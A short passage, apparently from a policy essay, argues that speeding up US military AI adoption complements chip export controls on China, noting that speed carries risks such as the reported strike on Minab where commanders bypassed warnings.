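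Smuggling can't undermine efforts to speed up the US military's adoption of AI, and these efforts don't require allies' agreement. They are harder to carry out than an export rule, because BIS can publish a new threshold in a day, while an armed force has to change the habits of thousands of units. Speed can also be dangerous. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the strike on Minab already had fast software, and needed an accurate target list more than a faster one. And if China's forces learned to use AI just as quickly, the United States would gain nothing relative to China, and only denying China hardware could then preserve the lead.
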